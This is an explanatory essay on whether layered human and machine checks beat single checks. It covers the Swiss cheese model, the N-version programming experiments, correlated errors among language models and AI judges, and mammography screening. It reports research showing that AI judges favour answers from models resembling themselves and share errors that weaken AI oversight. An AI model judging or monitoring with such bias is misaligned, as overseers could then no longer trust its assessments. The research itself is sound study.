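# Layered safeguards: whether people and machines checking each other are more reliable than either alone

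## What a layered safeguard is and when two layers beat one

A layered safeguard is a series of checks, or layers, that can each stop an error before it causes harm. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US health-research agency AHRQ, uses the example of preventing surgery on the wrong side of the body. Radiology staff follow a convention for telling left from right on images, the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and someone in the operating room rechecks the mark against the medical record. A layer can also be a machine, such as an alarm, a program that scans orders for mistakes, or an AI system that reads X-rays.

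Many safeguards mix people and machines. Safety researchers call an organisation that does this a sociotechnical system, meaning that its results depend on equipment, people, procedures and management together. Inspecting the equipment alone is therefore not enough to judge its safety.

Every check sometimes fails. Its miss rate is the share of real errors or hazards it does not flag, and a false alarm is a flag where nothing is wrong. People add a layer hoping it will catch what the existing one misses. Whether it does depends on how good each layer is, whether they miss the same cases, and whether the presence of one changes how the other behaves. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a machine together do better than the better of the two alone. Beating the person alone is an easier test, because a machine that outperforms the person could pass it unaided.

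### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Nuclear engineers call layered barriers defence in depth. A reactor has cooling equipment, automatic systems that act when pressure or temperature crosses a threshold, and heavy confinement around it, so that if one fails the others still work.

The best-known picture of layered safeguards is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied everyday slips. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces it to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air-safety investigation bureau, suggested depicting the planes as cheese. Reason published the drawing in its now familiar form in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000.

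Each slice of cheese stands for a barrier and each hole for a weakness in it. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes the holes as opening and closing at random, with harm following when they all line up by chance. Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are errors and rule violations by people at the front line, such as a misread dial or a skipped step. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers leave in the system, such as poor maintenance or inadequate training, and can go years without causing harm. Wreathall proposed the word "conditions" in place of Reason's earlier "errors" because a decision can leave a weakness behind without having been a mistake at the time. An accident can happen without an active failure. *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins, 2023) cites the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia,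 where the crews did nothing unsafe and the causes were management decisions made before launch.

Holes do not always line up by chance, because one latent condition can affect several layers. For example, a budget cut that shortens the training of both operators and inspectors opens a hole in the same place in two slices. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause, such as a shared assumption, data source or component, disables several layers together.

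### How the layers connect

How much protection two layers give depends on the rule that combines them. Under the most cautious rule, a flag from either the person or the machine is enough to halt an operation or hold an order. Requiring two people to consent before anything happens works the same way, because each has a veto. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) reports that handlers of nuclear weapons routinely work under such a two-man rule, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-man rule.

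The opposite rule requires both layers to raise a flag before anyone acts on it. This makes sense where a needless stop causes serious problems, but it lets through every hazard that either layer misses.

In an advisory arrangement, a person sees the machine's output and then decides; the machine cannot stop anything itself. Many AI tools work this way. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, against other available evidence. Researchers have measured this bias in radiologists reading mammograms. The alternative is separate judgement, where each layer decides before seeing the other's decision. Somebody then has to settle any disagreements in a further review, called arbitration. Some organisations arbitrate all flagged cases, including those on which the layers agree.

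### The arithmetic of two layers

Where either layer can stop the process, a hazard gets through only if both miss it. The probability of that is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The last factor is the conditional miss rate. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any layers, however they influence each other. Multiplying the two separate miss rates instead gives the right answer only when the misses are statistically independent, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't change the probability of a miss by the other.

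Suppose a person working alone misses 20% of hazards and a machine misses 30%. Out of 1,000 hazards, the machine misses 300. If their misses are independent, the person also misses 20% of those 300, so 60 hazards (6%) get past both. If the person instead misses half of the 300, because the same hazards are hard for both, 150 (15%) get through. The pair still misses fewer hazards than the person alone, but the improvement is 5 percentage points instead of 14.

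Now suppose the person sees the machine's output first and learns to assume that anything it hasn't flagged is safe. If they act on every flag but overlook 70% of the 300 hazards the machine missed, 210 of the 1,000 hazards get through. That is 21%, which is more than the person would have missed without the machine.

Overlapping blind spots alone cannot produce the 21% miss rate. When the layers judge separately, every hazard that both miss is also one of the person's own 200 misses, so the pair can never miss more than 20%, and at worst the machine adds nothing. The rate can reach 21% only if the machine's presence changes how the person works. The pair does worse than the person alone once the person overlooks more than two thirds of the hazards the machine missed. That threshold is the person's solo miss rate divided by the machine's, here 20/30. The example also understates the miss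 rate of the advisory arrangement, because real reviewers dismiss some correct flags. If the person dismisses one in ten of the machine's 700, another 70 hazards get through and the miss rate rises to 28%.

Two layers can fail to be independent even without any contact between them, because some hazards are harder for both to catch. Suppose half of the hazards are easy and half are hard. The person misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, and the machine misses 10% and 50%. Their average miss rates are still 20% and 30%. If the misses are independent within each group, 0.5% of the easy hazards and 17.5% of the hard ones get past both layers. That averages to 9%, which is 1.5 times the 6% found by multiplying the two averages. How much the misses overlap in practice has to be measured, and an experiment with 27 separately written programs tested the independence assumption directly.

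A second layer also has a cost. Say each layer wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases, independently of the other. The chance that neither does is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so if either can raise the alarm the combined false-alarm rate is 9.75%. With independence throughout, the rules compare like this:

| Arrangement | Hazards missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20% | 5% |
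| Machine alone | 30% | 5% |
| Either can stop the process | 6% | 9.75% |
| Both must agree on a flag | 44% | 0.25% |

When hazards are rare, a second layer can add far more false alarms than catches, which is hard to see from percentages alone. Among 10,000 cases with 100 real hazards, the person alone catches 80 and raises 495 false alarms, while the pair catches 94 and raises about 965. Those 14 extra catches come with some 470 extra false alarms, which is worthwhile if each hazard is a reactor accident but doubtful if each is a typing error. Arbitration can clear away many of the false alarms, but the arbiter makes mistakes too. An arbiter who wrongly dismisses a tenth of the correct flags reduces the number of hazards caught from 94 to about 85.

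### An imperfect AI as a second check

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes an unusually clear case for adding a mediocre machine to a competent person. It responds to Zhou and colleagues, whose LabSafety Bench tests how well AI models spot dangers in scientific laboratories. No model scored above 70% on identifying hazards, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models were unsafe to deploy for tasks such as designing experiments.

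Radpour objects that this treats the AI as if it worked alone. In a laboratory with a human researcher, a hazard goes unnoticed only when both miss it. The paper gives three examples. A person who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 60% together miss 8%. If the AI spots 70%, they miss 6%. If the person is tired on a night shift and spots only half, that person and the 70% AI miss 15%. On these figures, even the weaker AI cuts the share of hazards missed by the first person by more than half, from 20% to 8%.

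All three results multiply the layers' separate miss rates (0.2 × 0.4, 0.2 × 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.3), which assumes that the layers fail independently. Radpour justifies this assumption by arguing that people and language models fail for different reasons. A model does not tire, get tunnel vision in an emergency, or grow used to a dangerous shortcut after months of routine. The argument is plausible for lapses of attention, but failing for different reasons does not guarantee failing on different cases. An alert chemist and a language model are both likely to miss a hazard that is obscure or left out of the experiment's description, and then the easy-and-hard calculation applies.

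Radpour's paper describes correlated errors, "such as when humans defer uncritically to incorrect AI outputs", as the most dangerous regime, and says the gain depends on the person's willingness to cross-check and act on the AI's prompts. It then states that the errors of an AI in an advisory or audit role remain largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention. But it does not measure this correlation, and people can defer uncritically to an AI in an advisory role.

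How much this weakens the argument depends on the combination. With the 60% AI, the tipping point is 20/40, so the competent person does worse with the AI than alone if they overlook more than half of what it misses. The weaker the AI, the less the person can rely on it before the pair does worse than the person alone. On the night shift, even if the exhausted researcher heeds every flag and notices nothing else, the pair misses only the AI's 30%, compared with the 50% the researcher would miss alone. Radpour's conclusion therefore holds here even without independence, though in that extreme case the AI would do as well alone.

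Radpour also cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. The research compares clinicians with and without AI, so it doesn't show how the AI would have done alone. The three combinations leave out false alarms, which Radpour regards as "operational friction", minor beside a missed hazard. That ranking is fair for explosions, provided false alarms don't teach people to ignore the flags. The paper recommends that safety tests measure joint detection, the correlation of errors and how people respond to the AI. This recommendation holds whether or not errors are independent, and such tests would provide the number missing from the calculation.

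### How redundancy can backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. He described three ways this could happen, each of which also applies to many other kinds of checks.

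An added layer can itself cause a common-cause failure. Sagan illustrates this with aircraft engines, in extracts reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. A spare engine keeps the plane flying if another stops, but it can also explode or burn and take the other engines with it. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are catastrophic in this way. If, for illustration, each engine has a 1% chance of failing during a flight and the plane can fly on one, a single-engine plane goes down 1% of the time, a twin about 0.8%, and a three-engine plane about 1.2%, which is worse than having no spare. Sagan reports that Boeing did a calculation of this kind before giving the 777 two engines. An extra guard can similarly defeat the whole system if he works for the attackers.

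*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives a plainer example from maintenance. A three-engined Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in every engine because the mechanics had left the O-rings, which are small sealing rings, off all three newly fitted oil plugs. Having three engines protects against one engine wearing out, but not against a crew making the same mistake on all three.

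Sagan's next mechanism is shirking. Engineers based their theory of redundancy on parts, which have no awareness of each other, but people may try less hard when they know someone else is also checking. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) gives the example of her husband always filling the car's tank, so she stops looking at the fuel gauge and is stranded on the day he forgets. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects the same problem with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside-down, after more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman guesses that fewer reviewers might have caught the error. That may be right, but nobody tested a smaller review, and careful reviewers, however many there were, would miss a fault that doesn't show in the documents.

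Bunn showed that the value of extra guards depends on how much each one makes the others shirk. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force's overall effectiveness peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead had each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. Overall effectiveness then climbs to about 92% at five guards and declines only slowly. With a 5% reduction, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there through the range Bunn plotted. Extra guards can also make their colleagues more effective, because guards who expect to be outgunned say they would run, while a larger force might stand and fight. Bunn concluded that theory cannot settle the matter, but that mock attacks, which US nuclear sites already stage, could provide data.

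Sagan's remaining mechanism is added risk-taking. People who trust their backup go faster or launch in worse weather. The two-layer formula doesn't account for this, because it gives only the share of hazards that get through, not the number of hazards. If a second layer cuts the miss rate from 20% to 6% but its users take on four times as many hazards, the number that do harm rises by a fifth.

Sagan's main example is the Challenger launch of January 1986. Two O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed a joint in the shuttle's booster rocket, and engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, worried that the cold would make the primary ring slower to seal. Four senior Thiokol managers at first supported a postponement, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup ring. The cold had stiffened both rings. The official inquiry's report instead stressed pressure to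 launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed an engineering culture that had come to accept a known risk by following its own rules. Sagan's reading fits the managers' recorded words about the backup, but we can't tell from one launch how often faith in a backup changes a decision.

Some years later, Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* used a computer simulation to study all three mechanisms in a security force that hires more guards whenever the public feels unsafe. Common-cause failure was represented by infiltrators among the recruits, who made security fall after an initial rise. Shirking created inefficiency and made the infiltration problem worse. Risk-taking alone did not make the system backfire, but left it easy for infiltrators to upset. The simulation works out what follows from Sagan's assumptions, but it doesn't test whether real guards behave that way. Bunn wanted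 the exercises to test that.

### The Swiss cheese model's critics and defenders

A drawing of separate slices with random holes may mislead if layers can fail from a shared cause or weaken each other. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has pressed this point hardest. In a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, she calls Reason's model a new version of the domino model that the American safety writer H. W. Heinrich published in 1931, in which each event triggers the next. She adds that "independence of the barriers is assumed". In her theory, an accident is a failure to control a hazard, and investigators should find out why the whole structure of controls, from equipment to regulators, did not prevent the loss.

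Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, has a good answer to the criticism that Reason's model treats accidents like falling dominoes. One falling domino is enough to knock down the next, but in Reason's model a failed barrier does not make the next one fail, and the next one will normally prevent the accident. Each failure is necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient. The calculation for two layers has the same structure, since a hazard gets through only if both layers miss it.

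Hopkins concedes in a footnote that barriers are "often not fully independent of each other" and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but says "this is not the fault of the model". Critic and defender therefore agree about the facts but disagree about whether a picture is to blame for what its users leave out. There is a little evidence on how people read this picture. Perneger showed it without its labels to health professionals who used it regularly. According to Larouzee and Le Coze's account of the survey, only 30% recognised an active error as one of the holes, and few chose adding a barrier as a way to make the system safer. People who interpret the picture so differently are unlikely to find in it a warning about conditional miss rates, which it cannot show.

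Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker object to the model's depiction of an accident as a straight arrow through holes. Hollnagel calls the model "complex linear" because it includes latent conditions but still runs from cause to effect in one direction. In his view, this leads people to focus prevention on stronger barriers and overlook how causes and effects act on each other. Dekker argues that a static picture of separable parts encourages managers to perfect each part and neglect the whole. In later work he also criticises the search for causes after the event, because the past does not determine the future and hindsight distorts judgement.

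Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics attack the simplified drawing from 2000 and ignore Reason's other versions. One from 1995 has arrows running in both directions and describes an accident as a loss of control over risks, which is close to Leveson's language. They also count the model as systemic because it includes senior decision-makers. Reason granted that no experiment could refute the model, but said it was never meant to be scientific in that sense; he cared about its practical use. Academic rivalry and the market for safety consulting may have sharpened the attacks, as Larouzee and Le Coze suggest, but Reason and Wreathall ran a consultancy too, and a commercial motive has no bearing on whether barriers are independent. Hopkins's answer on hindsight is more relevant. Someone looking for a barrier that would have prevented an accident does not need to predict the future, and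 hindsight does harm mainly when the aim is to assign blame.

None of these replies deals with accidents in which every part works. Dulac and colleagues cite the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a spurious signal. The software treated the signal as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as designed. A second computer running to the same specification would also have shut off the engines, and measuring either computer's miss rate would not have revealed the problem beforehand, because the designers were mistaken about what would happen during the landing. Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways to design for safety. They would rather remove the hazard, for instance by replacing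 a dangerous material with a harmless one, or simplify the system so that its parts have fewer ways to interact.

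## Programs written independently that fail on the same inputs

It is hard to measure whether guards or inspectors make mistakes independently of each other. Software is much easier to test, because researchers can run two programs on the same million inputs and count the inputs on which both are wrong.

They first did this to test N-version programming, a way of building reliable software. Several teams separately write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Each version is a layer, and a wrong answer from it is a miss. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling the slats and flaps on its wings, and Swedish State Railways used a pair to control points and signals. Two versions cannot form a majority when they disagree, so the Airbus system responded safely by disconnecting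 itself, and the railway's system by turning the signals red. If both programs gave the same wrong answer, there was no disagreement to trigger these responses.

Some proponents hoped to build very reliable systems from lightly tested versions. One suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. These plans depended on the versions failing independently, and nobody had run an experiment designed to test whether they did.

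### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, describes an experiment that tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, and later a critic of the Swiss cheese model, asked students at both universities to write separate versions of the same program, part of a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar reflections, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. An earlier study had used the same problem, which allowed Knight and Leveson to remove ambiguities from the specification.

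The students, nine programmers at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs. To be accepted, a finished program had to pass 200 random tests, different for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. The 27 accepted programs then ran on one million random inputs. A program counted as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

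The programs were individually very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. The average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two failed on 551 of these, three failed on 343, and eight failed on two inputs.

Some coincidences would happen by chance, so the test compares this count with the number to expect from independent programs. Each program's own failure rate gives the probability that none of the 27 fails on an input, and the probability that exactly one does. Subtracting both from 1 leaves the probability P that two or more fail. Over n inputs, the number of coincident failures K should then be close to nP, and the distance between them, measured in standard deviations, is

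z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

The z statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. Calculating back from that value gives about 126 coincident failures expected under independence, a tenth of the number observed.

In some pairs, one program failed on every input where the other failed. Program 20, from Irvine, failed on only 0.09% of inputs, but these included all 323 where program 8, from Virginia, failed. As a second layer behind program 8, it would have caught none of those failures.

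### The faults behind the shared failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, about half of which appeared in two or more programs. The single-program faults they describe are slips. For example, one programmer wrote the wrong index in a list of coordinates, which caused 1,297 failures. The shared faults look more like misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one point was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did.

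No one had copied these mistakes, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused them. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. Even the program by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or programmers may make many individual slips as well, but compilers and tests catch most of those and leave the shared misconceptions. If the second explanation is right, testing each version more could reduce the number of faults while making the remaining ones more alike.

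### The critics and the reply

The most persistent critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a later UCLA experiment in which six versions contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

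Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after they first presented the result. They make a good case for the quality of their programs, which failed on 0.07% of inputs, whereas Kelly's eighteen programs had failed on 27%, though they acknowledge that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs. They also observe that the longer UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which makes versions more alike.

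Their most important point about the 82 faults is that two quite different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Those shared failures are what matter, because a voter compares outputs. In the 1986 experiment, some programs failed together because of faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code. The UCLA experiment counted identical faults and never tested whether programs failed independently, so it could not contradict the earlier result.

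A NASA-led study, with Kelly on the team, tested a method close to the one the critics recommended. Four universities produced twenty programs, and again the programs did not fail independently. This refutes the claim that a better process restores independence. A better process might still reduce the number of shared failures, but nobody had compared processes on the same problem. All of these experiments also used students. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence did not hold for the particular problem they set.

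### Why separate work does not make failures independent

A year before the experiment was published in full, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had explained why its result was likely. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* starts from the observation that some inputs are more difficult than others. An input's difficulty is the fraction of all the programmers one might have hired who would write a program that fails on it. Two separately written programs both fail on an input of difficulty d with probability d × d. Multiplying is valid for a single input because the programmers worked separately.

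The dependence appears when we average over all the inputs. The average of the squares is larger than the square of the average, and the difference is the variance of the difficulty:

P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. The coins don't influence each other, but both are tossed under the same condition. Similarly, the programs' failures would be independent only if every input were equally difficult.

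A person and a machine, or any two different checkers, may find different things difficult. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the general formula for an AI model that produces code and another that checks it. For two checkers it becomes

P(both miss) = (average miss rate of first) × (average miss rate of second) + covariance

The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for one checker tend to be hard for the other. In the earlier example of easy and hard hazards, where 9% got past both layers instead of 6%, the covariance was the extra 3 percentage points.

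The effect is much larger when failures are rare. Suppose no program fails on 99% of inputs, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on each of the remaining 1%, the hard inputs. In a million inputs, 10,000 are hard and a single program fails about 1,000 times. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once. Here both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, which is 100 times. If three programs vote, at least two of them fail on a hard input with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%, so the vote is wrong about 280 times in a million, compared with 1,000 times for a single program and about 3 times for a vote among programs that fail independently.

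Eckhardt and Lee made similar calculations for larger groups, using made-up failure rates for different inputs. In one case, a single program failed on two in every 10,000 inputs, and no input caused more than a tenth of programmers' versions to fail. Voting among five versions reduced failures about a hundredfold, compared with more than a hundred thousandfold if the versions had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen versions, whereas five would have been enough with independent failures. Voting can even increase failures. If 60% of programmers' versions fail on an input, the majority is usually wrong, and adding versions makes a wrong result more likely.

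### Methods that fail in different places

A positive covariance is likely when everyone works the same way, but not inevitable. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If the inputs that are hard under one method are easy under the other, the covariance is negative and the pair is more reliable than it would be if the two programs failed independently.

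Suppose instead that the second program fails on a tenth of a different 1% of inputs. Each program still fails 1,000 times in a million, but they never fail together, whereas we would expect one joint failure if their failures were independent. In practice, it is hard to know beforehand which methods differ in this way. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the field in *Modeling software design diversity* (2001). They found clear evidence that diverse versions can be expected to be somewhat more reliable than one version, but no agreement on how much. It also remained difficult to work out how reliable any particular system was.

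Ghanem defines the coincident-failure ratio as the observed rate of joint failures divided by the rate expected if the layers failed independently. A ratio of 1 means the layers are independent. A higher ratio means they fail together more often than independent layers would, and a lower one means they do so less often, which is the favourable case that Littlewood and Miller described. For two layers, the ratio equals the second layer's miss rate on hazards the first layer missed, divided by its overall miss rate. The ratio is 1.5 for the easy-and-hard hazards and about 10 for the 27 programs, counting every input on which at least two programs failed.

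Ratios from different settings are not directly comparable, because the highest possible ratio depends on the miss rates. If one layer misses 20% of hazards and another misses 30%, the ratio cannot exceed 3.3, since at most 20% of hazards can get past both. For two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand, the ratio could reach 1,000.

### The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

Hiring 27 programmers is expensive, which is one reason N-version programming stayed rare. AI coding agents, which write and correct whole programs from a description, have removed most of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent tools running 23 language models, and asked each model for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 screening tests. They then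 ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs, using the 1986 definition of failure.

The programs did not fail independently. At least two failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115.36 expected if their failures were independent. This ratio understates how alike most of the programs were, because one program failed 10,469 times and is involved in about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Without it, the ratio rises to around 14. Of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. In many of these pairs, the two programs came from different tools and used different programming languages.

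The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much too large, because the circle whose diameter is the longest side already contains the third point. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. Their explanation fits a less common fault, where the specification didn't say how to compare two angles, but the circle mistake looks like a plain error of the kind the students made with straight lines.

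Ron and colleagues then tried every group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a triple. The worst triple failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, triples would have averaged fewer than one failure each. When two programs in a triple make the same circle mistake, they outvote a third that gets it right.

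So redundancy can help a good deal even when programs don't fail independently, as the 1986 programs had already shown. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, running those programs in groups of three and taking a vote reduced the average failure rate from about 700 in a million to about 40. Their published failure counts imply that the rate would have fallen to about one in a million if the programs had failed independently. Anyone who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the system's safety, but the system would still have been safer than one program chosen at random.

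Voting compares less well with the best single program, because 27 of the 48 agent-written programs never failed and no vote can improve on that. Voting does reduce the risk of choosing a program that fails. All 48 had passed the screening, so a buyer picking one at random would have had a 56% chance of getting one that never failed, while a vote among three picked at random had a 68% chance of never failing.

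*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a broader study, found less benefit from writing programs independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve language models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests and checked the rest on about 30 tests per problem. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs of faulty solutions failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 71.8% did.

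Majority voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the gain expected from independence. Varying the programming language helped a little, but varying the instructions made almost no difference. The best pairing of models reached 97%, but its stronger member reached 98% alone, and no combination did better than the best single model.

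Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty solutions by hand. On one problem, 34 faulty solutions showed sixteen different patterns of failed tests, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged. Programs that fail on different tests can therefore share a misconception, and a different set of inputs might make them fail together.

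### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

With multiple-choice questions, researchers can also see whether two models make the same mistake. This matters for layered checks because a disagreement can send a case to arbitration even when both layers are wrong, but there is no warning if they give the same wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option an average of 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone, but that agreement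 still makes a second opinion less useful.

Some of the similarity comes from shared origins. On the first leaderboard, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same underlying architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their developers and architectures differed. On the second leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models, while a shared developer added only 2 points. Buying the second model from a different company therefore removes only part of the overlap.

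Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion about accuracy with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They take the agreement between two models, subtract the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, and divide by the largest possible excess. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than chance would predict, and the maximum is 1. More capable models scored higher.

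Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were right. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Models less accurate than the one that supplied the key scored too high, because their wrong answers counted as right wherever they matched its mistakes.

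Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite on their programming problems, where the weaker models' failures resembled each other and the stronger models' failures were more distinctive. The weak models shared crude faults, such as programs too slow for large inputs, which the strongest models avoided. The studies used different tasks and also different measures, since two programs can fail the same test with different wrong answers. It would be unsafe to assume that better models always fail more alike, or always less, without measuring it on the task in question.

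### AI judges built in different ways

If judges make the same errors because they work in the same way, a judge of a different design might avoid those errors, much as Littlewood and Miller's theory allows. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this in September and October 2026. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with "decision models", which read a text and a list of criteria and return only a probability for each permitted verdict. The study used two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and three fast language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, drawn from seven benchmarks with human ratings. The texts included student essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies.

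Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's 84 most confident errors on graded scales and what the three language models had said about the same items. Of the models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. This baseline is how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and the same human rating, so it already allows for a judge that is simply strict. For the Decider's confident errors, the figure was 86.5%, against a baseline of 47.9%. On the student essays, however, the language models repeated the Decider's confident errors no more often than the baseline.

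Some of these "errors" may be matters of opinion. Jev made 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, and 62 of those errors were on items where the raters disagreed. Machines that all side with the minority of raters are not obviously wrong. But the overlap is just as much of an obstacle for anyone who wants a second judge to catch departures from the human verdict.

It also limited how much combining judges could help. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated having a decision model settle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a language model. When the second stage was a fast language model, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when they chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. The arrangement often saved more than half the cost of the best language model, which may be reason enough to use it. A majority vote among the judges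 was not clearly more accurate than the best judge alone under any of the conditions they tried.

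## Breast cancer screening by radiologists and AI

Most European breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two specialists read every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast). Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* that double reading catches more cancers than a single reading but roughly doubles the work. Screening programmes are also short of radiologists. AI systems can now read the same images. Rao and Callison-Burch's AI judges mostly repeated each other's mistakes, but a radiologist and an AI system have less in common, so there is more hope that one will catch what the other misses.

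In Germany, the two readers work separately. If either finds an examination suspicious, they discuss it with a senior radiologist in a consensus conference. British centres call this step arbitration. Some arbitrate only disagreements, and others every case that either reader flags. If the case still looks suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. Most recalled women don't have cancer; in a large German study, about 15% did.

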